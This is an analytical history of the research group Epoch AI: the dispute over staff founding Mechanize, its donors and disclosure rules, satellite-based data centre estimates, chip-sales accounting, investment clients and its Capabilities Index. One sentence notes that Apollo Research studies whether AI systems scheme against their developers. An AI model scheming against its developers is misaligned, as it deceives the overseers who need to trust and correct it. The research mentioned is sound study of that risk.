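Both had a point. The burden of proof lies with the accusers, and one forum user who had suggested that the founders were already building Mechanize at Epoch made a weaker claim instead after finding no source. But plans can change, and Barnett's wording would allow some use of earlier work.

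The criticism also depends on which work it refers to. Anyone may use Epoch's public data, including Mechanize, which has cited an Epoch trend to argue for higher prices. Unpublished code or test problems, however, would give Mechanize something its competitors could not get. The founders' experience is probably worth more to the company than either, and Epoch could not have stopped them from taking it with them.

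### Do the founders' interests discredit their research?

The press also raised a conflict of interest. Arab Times reported that many people questioned how Besiroglu's role in a company that aimed to speed up AI fitted with his work at Epoch. If he had hoped to profit from automation while forecasting it, readers might reasonably wonder whether he had exaggerated.

The founders' forecasts give little support to this suspicion. In a podcast interview that thezvi summarises, Besiroglu and Erdil said they did not expect AI that could do everything a remote worker does until 2040 to 2045. Most people at the leading laboratories expected faster progress, and someone trying to excite investors would have had good reason to name an earlier date.

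The founders' work on the economics of automation deserves more suspicion. Epoch released *GATE*, its economic model of automation, only a few weeks before they announced the company. Epoch's published accounts don't include when they began planning the company, so readers can't tell which research they did with a business in mind. The timing may also have been innocent, since people who become convinced that automation is valuable are the most likely to start a company to provide it.

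Readers can check much of the research without knowing anyone's motives. For example, Besiroglu was a lead author of the 2024 study of algorithmic progress. Later experiments by Gundlach and colleagues implied a growth rate not far below the study's estimate, so there is no sign of gross exaggeration. *GATE* is much harder to check because its results depend on settings that nobody can yet measure.

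### Good wishes and the director's opinions

Epoch reposted the Mechanize announcement on X and wished the founders luck. The forum user who reported this said it felt like a "tacit endorsement". Employers often congratulate departing colleagues, and Epoch, which takes no position on whether faster AI is good, had no obvious reason to treat these founders coldly. But the repost also advertised the new company, and a plain statement that three colleagues were leaving would have been more neutral.

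Sevilla's posts that week made the good wishes look more significant. As in January, he favoured faster AI development and was not very worried about a violent takeover by AI. He expected AI to automate nearly all of society by about 2045, and gave a 15% chance that this would be bad for humans overall. He also opposed export controls on AI technology.

When people questioned him, he went further, saying he would not accept a 100-year delay to reduce the risk from 15% to 1%, because nearly everyone he knew would be dead by then. He would seriously consider the delay if it made the risk 100 times smaller, but he did not think people actually faced this choice.

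Some effective altruists objected that someone in Sevilla's position should not favour his own family. One compared him to a politician, who should give their own mother's interests no more weight than any other voter's. Another replied that Epoch could hardly help Sevilla's relatives without helping everyone else alive at the time. The first commenter answered that older people have more to gain from taking risks to get medical advances quickly, so someone thinking mainly of older relatives could still favour one age group over another.

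For Epoch's readers, it matters more whether these opinions influence its research. Sevilla replied that his views were not those of the organisation, whose staff disagreed with one another. He said he would remain its director and was not joining Mechanize. He added that *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness*, two widely read forecasts of very rapid progress, relied heavily on Epoch's work although he disagreed with both. This is good evidence that people can use the data without sharing his outlook. It is weaker evidence that his opinions don't influence which subjects Epoch chooses to study, where a director's opinions could have more effect.

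### "What is Epoch?"

Sevilla gave a fuller answer on 5 June 2025, seven weeks after the Mechanize announcement, in the statement he wrote for Epoch AI. He restated that Epoch was "decidedly neutral" on whether advancing AI would benefit society. He added that Epoch was "not a company incubator" but said it was natural for staff to grow in directions beyond the organisation.

Sevilla gave two examples, Apollo Research and Mechanize. Marius Hobbhahn, another of Epoch's founders, had left to start Apollo, which studies whether AI systems scheme against their developers. Sevilla noted that the two organisations were based on very different beliefs about AI, and said Epoch would work with people as long as their paths fitted its mission.

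The comparison supports Epoch's claim to neutrality, because it shows former staff moving in both directions. It doesn't address Leong's complaint that the Mechanize founders had made it harder for organisations like Epoch to employ people with unpopular views. Sevilla also didn't set a waiting period for departing staff or rules for employees who plan a company while still working at Epoch. Besiroglu and Erdil had intended to stay at Epoch for about a month after announcing their company.

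One sentence in the statement directly concerns Habryka's question. Sevilla wrote that if staff wanted to make money from work they had done at Epoch, "we might negotiate deals with them at a fair price", with Epoch's mission as the priority. He did not explain how Epoch would set the price or who would approve a deal.

Charging for such work is better than giving it away. American law forbids charities from selling valuable assets to insiders for less than they are worth or giving them away to insiders, and the money could pay for more public research. But critics who don't want safety donations to help build more capable AI would object to a sale whatever the price.

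It is unclear whether Epoch ever made such a deal with Mechanize. Epoch AI's list of clients and partners does not include Mechanize, but the list can omit small engagements, and a licence for old work might not count as an engagement. A large deal is unlikely, since Barnett said Mechanize did not plan to make substantial use of earlier work.

### The board and the disclosure rules

Epoch got its own board when it separated from its fiscal sponsor in early 2025. The change was probably under way before the Mechanize announcement, so it is better understood as part of Epoch's growth than as a response to the criticism. Two of the board's four members, Ajeya Cotra and Tom Davidson, had done well-known research on AI forecasting at Open Philanthropy.

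Directors who understand the subject can ask better questions, but the board's links to Coefficient Giving, Epoch's main donor, make it less independent than a board of outsiders would be. This matters more because Coefficient Giving provides so much of Epoch's money. Epoch AI says it raised $10.3 million in 2025, and it lists about $8.6 million from Coefficient Giving that year. If Epoch counted those grants in full, Coefficient Giving provided more than 80% of the total.

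The disclosure rules have improved since the dispute over FrontierMath. In the June statement, Sevilla repeated the promise to be open about funding. He added that Epoch would keep ownership of future benchmarks and give AI companies equal access to them, by publishing them or selling access to any company.

Epoch also publishes a list of its donors and clients. It includes donations of $70,000 or more, usually with the month and amount, though not the amount of a December 2025 grant from Schmidt Sciences. Readers can now see that Epoch takes money both from Jaan Tallinn, who worries about AI risk, and from companies that build AI.

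The same page discloses that Epoch invests some of its funds in semiconductor and AI shares, as part of a diversified portfolio. Epoch reasons that these shares would do well in the scenarios where its work matters most, so it would have more money when it most needed it. This is a sensible hedge, but it gives Epoch a financial interest in the success of the industry it studies. Readers can't judge whether that interest is trivial without knowing how much Epoch has invested.

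These rules mostly address secrecy about who was paying, the problem that FrontierMath exposed. Mechanize raised a separate concern that employees might have commercial plans related to their research. The funding page covers Epoch's own investments but not those of individual staff, and readers of a future Epoch forecast would still not learn from it whether an author was preparing to start a company.

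### What donors might be owed

One forum commenter asked whether Epoch should return donors' money if its views had changed since receiving it. In February 2023 Epoch was raising funds to cover its work through September 2025, so it could have been spending donations long after its leaders' opinions had shifted. The commenter did not accuse Epoch of wrongdoing, and said the answer would depend on what it had told donors.

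If a left-wing campaign group became moderate with several years of donations still in the bank, it would be hard to justify spending that money on its new cause. The case against Epoch is weaker because its donors paid for research on AI trends rather than advocacy, and it went on producing that research. Another commenter asked whether 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that had decided to concentrate on AI, should also repay its donors, and how anyone would decide which changes of focus require repayment.

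A donor who gave specifically because Epoch's leaders worried about AI risk might still feel misled. Sevilla said he had tried to be open about his changing views but had not had time to announce every update. Including a short statement of purpose with each appeal for money would take little effort and prevent much of this problem. Epoch has had such a statement since June 2025, so later donors have less reason to complain.

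### What the funders did next

Epoch's largest donor has greatly increased its support. The table gives the grants that Epoch AI lists from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy.

| Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | $1,960,000 | General support |
| February 2023 | $188,558 | Research on AI "worldviews" |
| April 2023 | $6,922,565 | General support |
| April 2024 | $4,132,488 | General support |
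| March 2025 | $70,000 | Improvements to FrontierMath |
| April 2025 | $8,500,000 | General support |
| March 2026 | $2,740,000 | Public data centre tracker |
| July 2026 | $600,000 | Computing budget |
| October 2026 | $22,732,096 | General support |

The date of the $4,132,488 award is uncertain. Good Ventures' *Epoch AI — General Support (2025)* gives it as February 2025, not April 2024. Good Ventures is a foundation that funds many of the grants Open Philanthropy recommends. If its date is right, the award followed Sevilla's January comments about favouring slightly faster AI. The two organisations may have recorded different stages of the same grant.

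The $8.5 million grant of April 2025 is poor evidence of how the funder reacted to Mechanize. Epoch gives only the month of the grant, and Mechanize announced itself on April 17, so the funder may have decided before then. Even if it decided a few days later, its grantmakers would have done most of their work before the announcement.

The 2026 grants are much better evidence, because by then Coefficient Giving had plenty of time to consider the departures and Sevilla's statements. It gave Epoch about $26.1 million between March and October that year, nearly twice its total before April 2025.

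Coefficient Giving, the funder, explained its reasons in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, written after August 2026. It described Epoch as a "public source of truth on the trajectory of AI" that was roughly tripling its capacity. Epoch would expand its data and benchmarking work and add programmes on the economics of AI. Two grantmakers, Catherine Brewer and Luke Muehlhauser, had recommended a renewal of $68 million over three years. The October grant is almost exactly a third of that, so it is probably the first year's payment.

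Coefficient Giving also uses Epoch's numbers in its own forecasts, so it knows first-hand whether the research is useful. It thought that transformative AI might arrive within a few years, and was expanding its grants across the field to give organisations time to hire and plan. Some of the increase in Epoch's funding reflects that expansion.

Other donors concerned with AI risk also funded Epoch. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $195,000 in May 2026 and $451,000 in October, according to Epoch AI.

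These grants show that Coefficient Giving, Epoch's largest donor, did not feel cheated enough to stop funding it. But Coefficient Giving did not mention Mechanize or explain how it weighed the risk that Epoch's staff or research might speed up AI, so the grants don't show that the critics were wrong about harm. Epoch calls itself neutral on AI progress, but Coefficient Giving still supports it as part of the effort to make AI safe, and named it as an example in a post about the donor's own work on AI safety and biosecurity.

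## 2025 to 2026: tracking chips and data centres from outside

Epoch's original database depends on developers describing their models, and many leading companies now reveal less about training than they did in 2022. Even developers who release their models publicly often leave out the hardware. Hugging Face reviewed the 4,000 most-downloaded models on its model-sharing site in May 2026 for *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, which cites DeepSeek as an example. The press has widely reported that DeepSeek trained models on Huawei's Ascend chips, but its technical reports and model descriptions don't mention them.

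A company can keep a training run secret, but a data centre that uses as much electricity as a city is harder to hide because it needs permits, a substation and rows of cooling machines outdoors. Measuring sites and chips also captures the compute that companies use for experiments and serving customers, which a list of training runs leaves out.

Epoch's earlier work on infrastructure relied on what companies said. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) collected public data on more than 500 systems but covered only 10% to 20% of the world's capacity. In November 2025 Epoch opened a database of 13 large American data centres, using satellite images and permits to check company claims. It presented the project as a way to reveal the sites' true capacity. Datasets on chip sales, owners and users followed in 2026. Secrecy about training surely made the new data more valuable, though Epoch did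 not say it had prompted the data centre project.

### From cooling fans to chips

Epoch AI's *Methodology* for data centres describes a process that works roughly like this:

1. Staff find a site through news, company announcements, permits or satellite images. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data centre in Ohio, they came across Amazon and Microsoft sites nearby.
2. They check that it is an AI data centre. The signs are large cooling units outside the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and a substation. Permits often give the number and size of the generators, which is a rough guide to the site's peak power.
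3. They count the cooling units and measure the fans. A statistical model based on hundreds of commercial products estimates how much heat each unit can remove.
4. They convert cooling capacity into IT power, the power available to the computing equipment. This works because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat.
5. They work out which chips the site probably contains and how many that power could run, then convert the number to H100-equivalents.

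The main formulas are:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

number of chips = IT power / power per chip, including its share of the servers and network

The cooling overhead allows for heat from other equipment, such as lighting. Staff estimate the whole site's power by multiplying IT power by 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies and 1.4 for others, unless they have better evidence.

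One Google building in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gives a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 MW by an industry rule of thumb.

Few sites can be checked this well. Product specifications suggest that the true cooling capacity could be as little as half or as much as twice the model's estimate. Where Epoch's staff had other evidence, such as a known number of chips, the estimates were 77% to 118% of the expected value. But the staff had also used that evidence to adjust the model, so it would be less accurate on an unfamiliar site than this comparison suggests.

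Misidentifying the type of cooling can make an estimate badly wrong. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the model for cooling towers gave 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size. The machines turned out to be air-cooled condensers. The model doesn't work for Amazon's standard buildings, which can each hold tens of thousands of chips, because they have no obvious fans outside.

The type of chip is often a guess too. If nobody has disclosed it, staff assume the owner installed the chips it was buying about three months earlier.

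### Stargate Abilene, building by building

OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has eight similar buildings, and companies have said more about it than about most sites. Oracle owns the chips, and a developer called Crusoe built the site. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* gives each building 103 MW of IT power, a figure Crusoe had reported. The calculation goes as follows:

- The first building holds about 50,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. Each counts as roughly 2.5 H100-equivalents, which makes about 127,000.
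- Eight buildings have 8 × 103 = 824 MW and about 1.02 million H100-equivalents.
- At Epoch's standard cost of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, the site cost about $31 billion.

The figure for an Abilene building can be checked against a stock market filing by SpaceX, which now owns xAI. SpaceX reported that 110,000 GB200s at its Colossus 2 site used about 210 MW, or 1,900 watts each. At that rate, adding Epoch's usual 14% for other computing equipment, 50,000 chips would need 109 MW, only 6% above the Abilene figure.

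Total power is less certain. Epoch AI's six sources gave figures of 139 to 190 MW per building, including cooling and other equipment. Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. Across eight buildings, the range is 1.1 to 1.5 GW.

The biggest doubt is how much of the site was running. On 10 September 2026 Oracle told investors that it had delivered six buildings with 618 MW, or 103 MW each. This confirms Crusoe's figure but does little to test the accuracy of the cooling model. Oracle gave no date for the last two buildings. Epoch's staff estimated that they would be ready in early November, because an earlier building had taken about seven months from a similar stage of construction. If the last two were not ready, the site had only 618 MW and 764,000 H100-equivalents, a quarter less than Epoch's current figures.

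Satellite images were most useful for dating construction. *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*, by Cleanview, a company that tracks data centres, repeats Crusoe's announcement that the first two buildings were operational after 12 months. Epoch's staff saw trucks and construction equipment still at the second building in late September 2025, and dated the start of its full operation to 24 December.

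### The largest sites in December 2026

Colossus 2 is first in Epoch AI's newest ranking, ahead of Amazon's New Carlisle site, which led in early November. It is already within the range that Epoch forecast for a single site in 2030.

| Site | Chip owner | IT power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 MW | 818,000 |
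| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 MW | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 MW | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 MW | 769,000 |

If Abilene's last two buildings were not running, it would drop to fifth place in both power and computing capacity. New Carlisle has more power than Abilene but less computing capacity because its chips do fewer operations per watt. Chips also get more efficient over time, so the record for computing capacity at one site has grown faster than the record for power. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the computing record has doubled every seven months since 2024, and the power record every ten.

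The 99 sites in the database have a combined capacity of 15.7 GW of IT power, or 20.4 GW with cooling and other equipment. Average consumption is typically 60% to 80% of capacity, so using these totals as a measure of electricity demand would overstate it.

### Counting chips from company accounts

Epoch's staff estimate the world's stock of AI chips mostly from financial reports. For Nvidia, the largest seller, Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip sales starts with quarterly revenue from AI computing. Staff split this revenue among chip models using Nvidia's comments to investors, then divide each model's revenue by its average price.

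For example, Nvidia sold about $11 billion worth of Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, in the quarter ending January 2025. Epoch puts the price of a GB200 at $33,000 to $42,000, so that revenue would correspond to 260,000 to 330,000 chips. The price is usually the least certain part of the calculation, because Nvidia keeps most of its prices secret and earns some of its revenue from complete servers.

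Other companies require different methods. Google doesn't publish the number of its TPU chips, so Epoch's staff estimate what it pays Broadcom, which helps design them and arranges their production, and divide that by an estimated price per chip. The price combines the cost of the parts with Broadcom's profit margin. The staff rely mainly on the company's disclosure for Amazon and on outside analysts for Huawei.

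In late 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave sales figures that allowed a rare check of Epoch's estimates. He said Nvidia had sold 4 million chips of the H100's generation and 3 million Blackwells, excluding China. Epoch's estimates were 4.3 million and 2.54 million. The Blackwell estimate is about 15% too low, and rounding can't explain the difference. Epoch's staff may have assigned too much revenue to the older generation or assumed too high a price for the newer one.

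The close match for the older chips is weaker evidence than it looks. Epoch AI later found a programming error that had made the chip prices it used for 2024 and 2025 too high. Correcting the error pushed estimated sales above Huang's number, so staff raised their price assumptions, and the total hardly changed. This was a sensible use of a reliable disclosure, but it means Huang's number can't independently confirm the estimate.

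### Owners and users

Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip ownership divides the chips among owners by combining Nvidia's statements about its largest customers with analysts' estimates. Analysts attributed about 19% of Nvidia's revenue to Microsoft. Data centre products made up about 88% of Nvidia's revenue, so Microsoft's share of AI chip sales was a little over 21%.

Staff then compare these shares with each company's capital spending. They raised Meta's share from 11% to about 13% for 2025, because keeping it at 11% would have meant that Meta was spending a smaller part of its fast-growing budget on Nvidia chips than before, which seemed implausible. They put chips they can't assign in a large "Other" category.

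Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity by the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. In April 2026 it found that it had counted some of Oracle's chips twice, the second time under "Other", which added about a million H100-equivalents, or 5%, to the total. The same month it added estimates of Nvidia chips smuggled into China.

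Owning chips is different from using them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs, while Google and Meta divide their chips between AI research, other products and, in Google's case, cloud customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for December 2025:

| Developer | H100-equivalents used | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000 to 2,185,000 |
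| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000 to 2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000 to 1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000 to 1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000 to 700,000 |

The ranking of the top two could easily be wrong, since OpenAI's whole interval lies inside Google DeepMind's. The estimate for OpenAI has a firmer basis because the company disclosed its power capacity, which rose from about 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 to 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Its computing capacity grew faster, about 17-fold in two years, as it moved to more efficient chips.

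### Doubling every seven months or every nine

Epoch has published two growth rates that seem to conflict. Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds* that capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. In October 2026 Epoch reported that the capacity sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months.

Total computing capacity can grow at a different rate from annual sales. Suppose manufacturers sell 1 unit of capacity in the first year, 6 in the second, 15 in the third and 37.5 in the fourth. The totals are then 1, 7, 22 and 59.5. In the last year sales grow 2.5-fold but the total grows 2.7-fold, because the stock from before the surge was small. If sales kept growing 2.5-fold, the total's growth would gradually slow to the same rate. This pattern fits Epoch AI's November estimate that total capacity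 had grown 2.6-fold in a year.

Most of the gap between the published rates, however, comes from the periods they cover. Emberson also fitted the 3.3-fold trend to quarterly sales, although the headline describes total capacity. That trend includes 2023, when sales grew about sixfold after the release of ChatGPT and the H100. In the example, one year of sixfold growth and two years of 2.5-fold growth average 3.3-fold a year.

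The newer rate is therefore the better starting point for a forecast. At that rate, annual sales grow about 16-fold in three years, compared with 36-fold at the older rate. Growth may have slowed further during the period the newer rate covers, but the evidence is not statistically significant, and buyers may have been between generations of chips.

### Foreign sites, unfinished sites and late ones

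The database covered about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity at launch and 46% in December 2026, though that estimate is very uncertain. Coverage is still best in the United States, where local governments often put permits online. Epoch's staff accept smaller sites in other countries to balance the database. Some of the imbalance reflects a real difference between countries, since customs records suggest that about 72% of AI computing capacity sold since 2022 went to the United States and 10% to China.

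Chinese sites require more guesswork. At Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia, staff judged that buildings were running after seeing parked cars, water vapour above the cooling towers and the coloured smears that moving fans leave in satellite images. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the campus has 170 MW of power and computing capacity equivalent to 81,000 H100s. This is less than 40% of Abilene's computing capacity per megawatt, but the comparison depends on staff having identified the chips correctly.

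Epoch AI's data includes planned sites, which are easy to mistake for existing ones. In July 2026 Epoch's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* projected 1,400 MW and 3.6 million H100-equivalents for a Texas site that had no computing power online. Epoch includes a planned site only after construction has started and completion looks reasonably likely, which excludes many announced sites. Plans still change after that. According to Epoch, OpenAI dropped a plan to expand the Abilene site to 2.1 GW, and Microsoft took a neighbouring 900 MW site.

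Epoch AI's staff also correct their estimates. In April 2026 they lowered their estimate of Prometheus's planned capacity from 1.2 million to 1.0 million H100-equivalents after an industry expert said that some of the buildings they had counted were not for AI.

The first forecasts were too optimistic about timing. In November 2025 Epoch's staff named five sites that would probably pass 1 GW of total power in 2026. The last column below shows Epoch's later estimates for each site, with its usual allowances for cooling applied.

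| Site | Forecast for passing 1 GW | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January 2026 | Around March |
| Colossus 2 | February | By mid-June |
| Fairwater Atlanta | March, borderline | Not reached, about 0.86 GW |
| Prometheus | May | Not reached, about 0.8 to 0.95 GW |
| Abilene | July | About November, if all eight buildings are running |

All five missed their dates, though three had probably passed 1 GW by December. Epoch did better on size. It predicted that Colossus 2 would reach 1.4 million H100-equivalents in 2026, and the newest estimate is slightly higher. Epoch's estimates of a site's size therefore deserve more trust than its predicted opening month.

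Colossus 2 also offers one of the best tests of the satellite method. For June 2026, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* derived 946 MW of IT power from SpaceX's filing, and estimated about 850 MW from the cooling equipment and about 900 MW from the gas turbines. Agreement within about 10% is impressive for satellite estimates, although staff had to interpret what SpaceX meant by "compute power" to derive the filing figure.

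### Exact locations and security

Epoch publishes the exact locations of data centres, and AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data centers near you* puts 96 of them on a public map. Epoch's satellite images also mark substations, generators and gas turbines, which could in principle help someone plan an attack.

This does not seem to have become a prominent public objection to Epoch's work, and Epoch's published methodology does not discuss the risk. The map probably adds little danger for famous sites, because companies announce them, local governments publish their permits, and anyone can buy satellite images. The research firm SemiAnalysis already sells a similar satellite-based model to companies, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. This reasoning is weaker for the sites Epoch's staff discovered themselves, because their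 owners had not publicised them.

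## 2025 to 2026: investors and laboratories as users and clients

Epoch AI gives away most of its research but also sells some. Clients can commission reports, model tests and monitoring of data centres, including those not in its public database. Epoch AI has also offered one-hour calls with a senior analyst, for example to check a company's claims about how much compute it used to train a model. Its private clients include investment firms and several of the laboratories whose models it tests.

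### Two investment firms

Epoch names two investment clients. Bridgewater Associates, a large hedge fund, bought consultations for its AIA Labs in 2025 and 2026. According to Bridgewater's *AIA Labs*, the lab is building an "artificial investor" meant to do everything investors do at least as well as human experts. In 2025 Sequoia Capital Global Equities, an investment fund linked to the venture capital firm Sequoia, paid for research on trends in scaling reinforcement learning.

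These payments show that professional investors valued Epoch's advice, but they don't show how the investors used it. Epoch doesn't mention a publication from either project in its client list. Barber and Denain's public article on reinforcement learning environments covers a subject close to Sequoia's, but they acknowledge no investment client in it, so there is little reason to think that Sequoia paid for it. Bridgewater's "consultations" could equally have been advice on AI companies or help with building its own system.

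### Can AI companies make money?

Investors can also get a lot from Epoch for free. Epoch AI (2025) launched its database of AI companies in September 2025, and *The finances of AI* collects its articles on how those companies earn and raise money. They may come across Epoch's figures in the press too. Epoch AI lists a July 2025 Financial Times article on the race for AI capacity among its notable mentions.

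In *Can AI companies become profitable?*, Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) worked with Exponential View, a technology newsletter, to study the economics of OpenAI's GPT-5. A forum user called nl quoted their estimate that GPT-5 had a gross margin of about 30%. At that margin, OpenAI spent about $70 on the compute to serve customers for every $100 they paid. A typical software company has a margin of 60% to 80%.

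The gross margin leaves out the cost of developing the model, so whether GPT-5 made money depends on how one counts that cost. nl thought OpenAI should spread part of it over the later models in the GPT-5 series. Suppose development cost $60 for every $100 of revenue. GPT-5 alone would then lose $30, but if two later models earned as much and shared the cost equally, each of the three would make $10. This works only if the later models need little new research, which seems unlikely.

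The estimates are also uncertain. In March 2026, less than six weeks after publishing the article, Sevilla and colleagues raised their estimate for the cost of serving users and lowered the one for sales and marketing, after hearing from people familiar with the matter.

### How investors financed Anthropic's chips

Epoch AI's forecasts of continued scaling depend on investors being willing to pay for it. *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) tests this condition in the case of Anthropic, which announced a $50 billion investment in American infrastructure in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. The article traces nearly $50 billion of debt, with about $15.2 billion for building five data centres and $34.5 billion for more than 1 GW of Google's TPU chips.

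The chip deal works like this:

1. A company created for the deal borrows the money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years.
2. Anthropic's lease payments cover the interest and repay the debt.
3. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which profits from sales of the chips, can take over the lease or arrange for someone to buy them.
4. If a sale doesn't raise enough, Broadcom makes up the shortfall on most of the debt, up to a reported $29 billion.

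The lenders fall into three groups:

| Group | Amount | Interest rate | Broadcom's support |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury yields | Yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |

If Anthropic stopped paying while it still owed the full amount, and the chips sold for $20 billion, the A1 and A2 lenders would receive that $20 billion and Broadcom would owe them another $10 billion. The B lenders would get nothing. If the A2 lenders had demanded the B rate, annual interest would have been $660 million higher. Broadcom's support accounts for only part of this saving, because the A2 lenders are also repaid before the B lenders.

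Epoch AI concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute growth. There is good evidence for this. Investors lent $4.5 billion without Broadcom's support, and much of the financing came together before Anthropic's revenue surged in 2026. But The Information concluded that capital, not compute, was becoming the main bottleneck. It said data centres might need nearly $7 trillion in investment by 2030.

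Both could be right, because one of the industry's most sought-after borrowers may be able to raise money that others cannot. Suppliers' guarantees may also be hard to extend. Broadcom and its partners want to finance more than 20 GW of chips by 2028. At the first deal's price, 20 GW would require up to $690 billion of debt, and Broadcom would have to support about $600 billion of it to cover the same share as in that deal. Lenders might reasonably doubt a promise that large.

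### Laboratories as clients

Besides the *AI in 2030* forecast, which Google DeepMind commissioned, AI companies have mostly paid Epoch to build tests or to run them. Epoch AI lists these projects, with some details in its report on 2025:

- Google DeepMind paid for an evaluation of the mathematical abilities of Gemini Deep Think in 2025, and for a test of its "AI co-mathematician" on FrontierMath in 2026.
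- xAI paid for a similar evaluation of Grok 4 in 2025.
- OpenAI, which had funded FrontierMath, commissioned a harder tier of 50 research-level problems. In 2026 it also paid for an audit of the benchmark's data and for work on checking answers to unsolved problems.
- Anthropic paid for a small pilot of a new benchmark in 2024.

A laboratory that pays Epoch to test one of its models can choose the model and the subject, and it will prefer those where it expects to do well. Epoch also tests models from many companies on the same benchmarks, so readers can at least compare a commissioned result with Epoch's other scores.

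### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Google DeepMind also funded the research behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which puts models that took different tests on one scale. Suppose model A scores 90% on an easy test and model B scores 40% on a hard one. These scores alone aren't enough to tell which model is better. But if model C scored 95% on the easy test and 20% on the hard one, C did better than A on the easy test and B did better than C on the hard one, so B is probably the best of the three.

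The ECI extends this reasoning to many models and benchmarks at once. In the current method, described by Epoch AI, each model has a capability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. Epoch AI compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning tasks, with ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4.

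| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Expected score at an ECI of 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at an ECI of 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | About 35 | About 13 |

For a model with an ECI of 150, the ARC-AGI calculation is 0.21 × (150 − 145.4) = 0.966, which gives 1 / (1 + e^(−0.966)) = 72%. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models near its own difficulty, while WeirdML can compare models across a wider range.

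A computer estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by finding the values that best fit all the scores. For the paper on the method, Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores, covering only about a fifth of the possible combinations of model and benchmark. Their capability estimates explained 85% of the variation in another measure, models' "time horizons", which describe how long a person would need for the tasks a model can complete.

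The scale's zero point and unit size are arbitrary, as they are for temperature. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, 24 points above GPT-5. That gap is larger than the 20 points between the two reference models, but it does not mean that Fable is 16% more capable than GPT-5.

In the same month, Epoch switched to a Bayesian version of the method, which gives a range of plausible values for each model. A model now needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to qualify, because a score near zero or 100% shows only that the test was much too hard or much too easy for that model.

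A single number hides differences between models. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's models did better than their overall capability predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that used images. The choice of benchmarks also affects the number. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would nearly double its influence, although the questions would be the same. Benchmarks also cover only part of real work. In November 2026, Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own staff's work, and none met its standard for an employee, including the two with the highest ECI scores.

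According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, Epoch has full rights over the ECI despite Google DeepMind's funding, and the index's code is public. This arrangement is much better than FrontierMath's original one because every laboratory can use the method on the same terms.

### Looking for a sudden acceleration

Ho and colleagues also used the method to look for sudden accelerations in AI progress. They fitted two straight lines to the best models' scores over time and divided the later slope by the earlier one. The best fit put the break between the lines in April 2024, a few months before the first reasoning models came out. Scores rose by 0.35 units a year on the paper's scale before the break and by 0.69 after it. This was 1.95 times as fast, just below the threshold of 2 they had set for an acceleration.

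They had first tested the method on simulated data. With a moderate amount of noise, it detected a real doubling within two or three months. But when the simulation contained no acceleration, the method reported one 38% of the time on average.

That is a high rate of false alarms. Suppose there is a 10% chance that progress has really accelerated, and the method always detects it when it has. In 100 such situations, the method would raise about 10 correct alarms and 34 false ones, so less than a quarter of its alarms would be correct. Ho and colleagues recommended treating an alarm as a reason to investigate further, not as proof.

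### How Google DeepMind and Anthropic use the method

Google DeepMind applies the method to models it has not released. Rohin Shah, who described this in a reply to Epoch's survey, added that his colleagues were trying to extend the method to forecast dangerous capabilities. He thought this was promising but did not know whether they would use it. A score for an unreleased model could help a laboratory decide whether the model needs more safety work, but could equally help it judge how far it is behind a competitor.

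Anthropic's use is better documented. For each major model, it publishes a system card, which reports the tests it ran before release. In the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic introduced its own version of the index, the Anthropic ECI. The Anthropic ECI combines Epoch's public data with results from Anthropic's private tests and covers about 300 models, most of them from Epoch's dataset. Most of its several hundred benchmarks are Anthropic's own, so its scores are not comparable with Epoch's.

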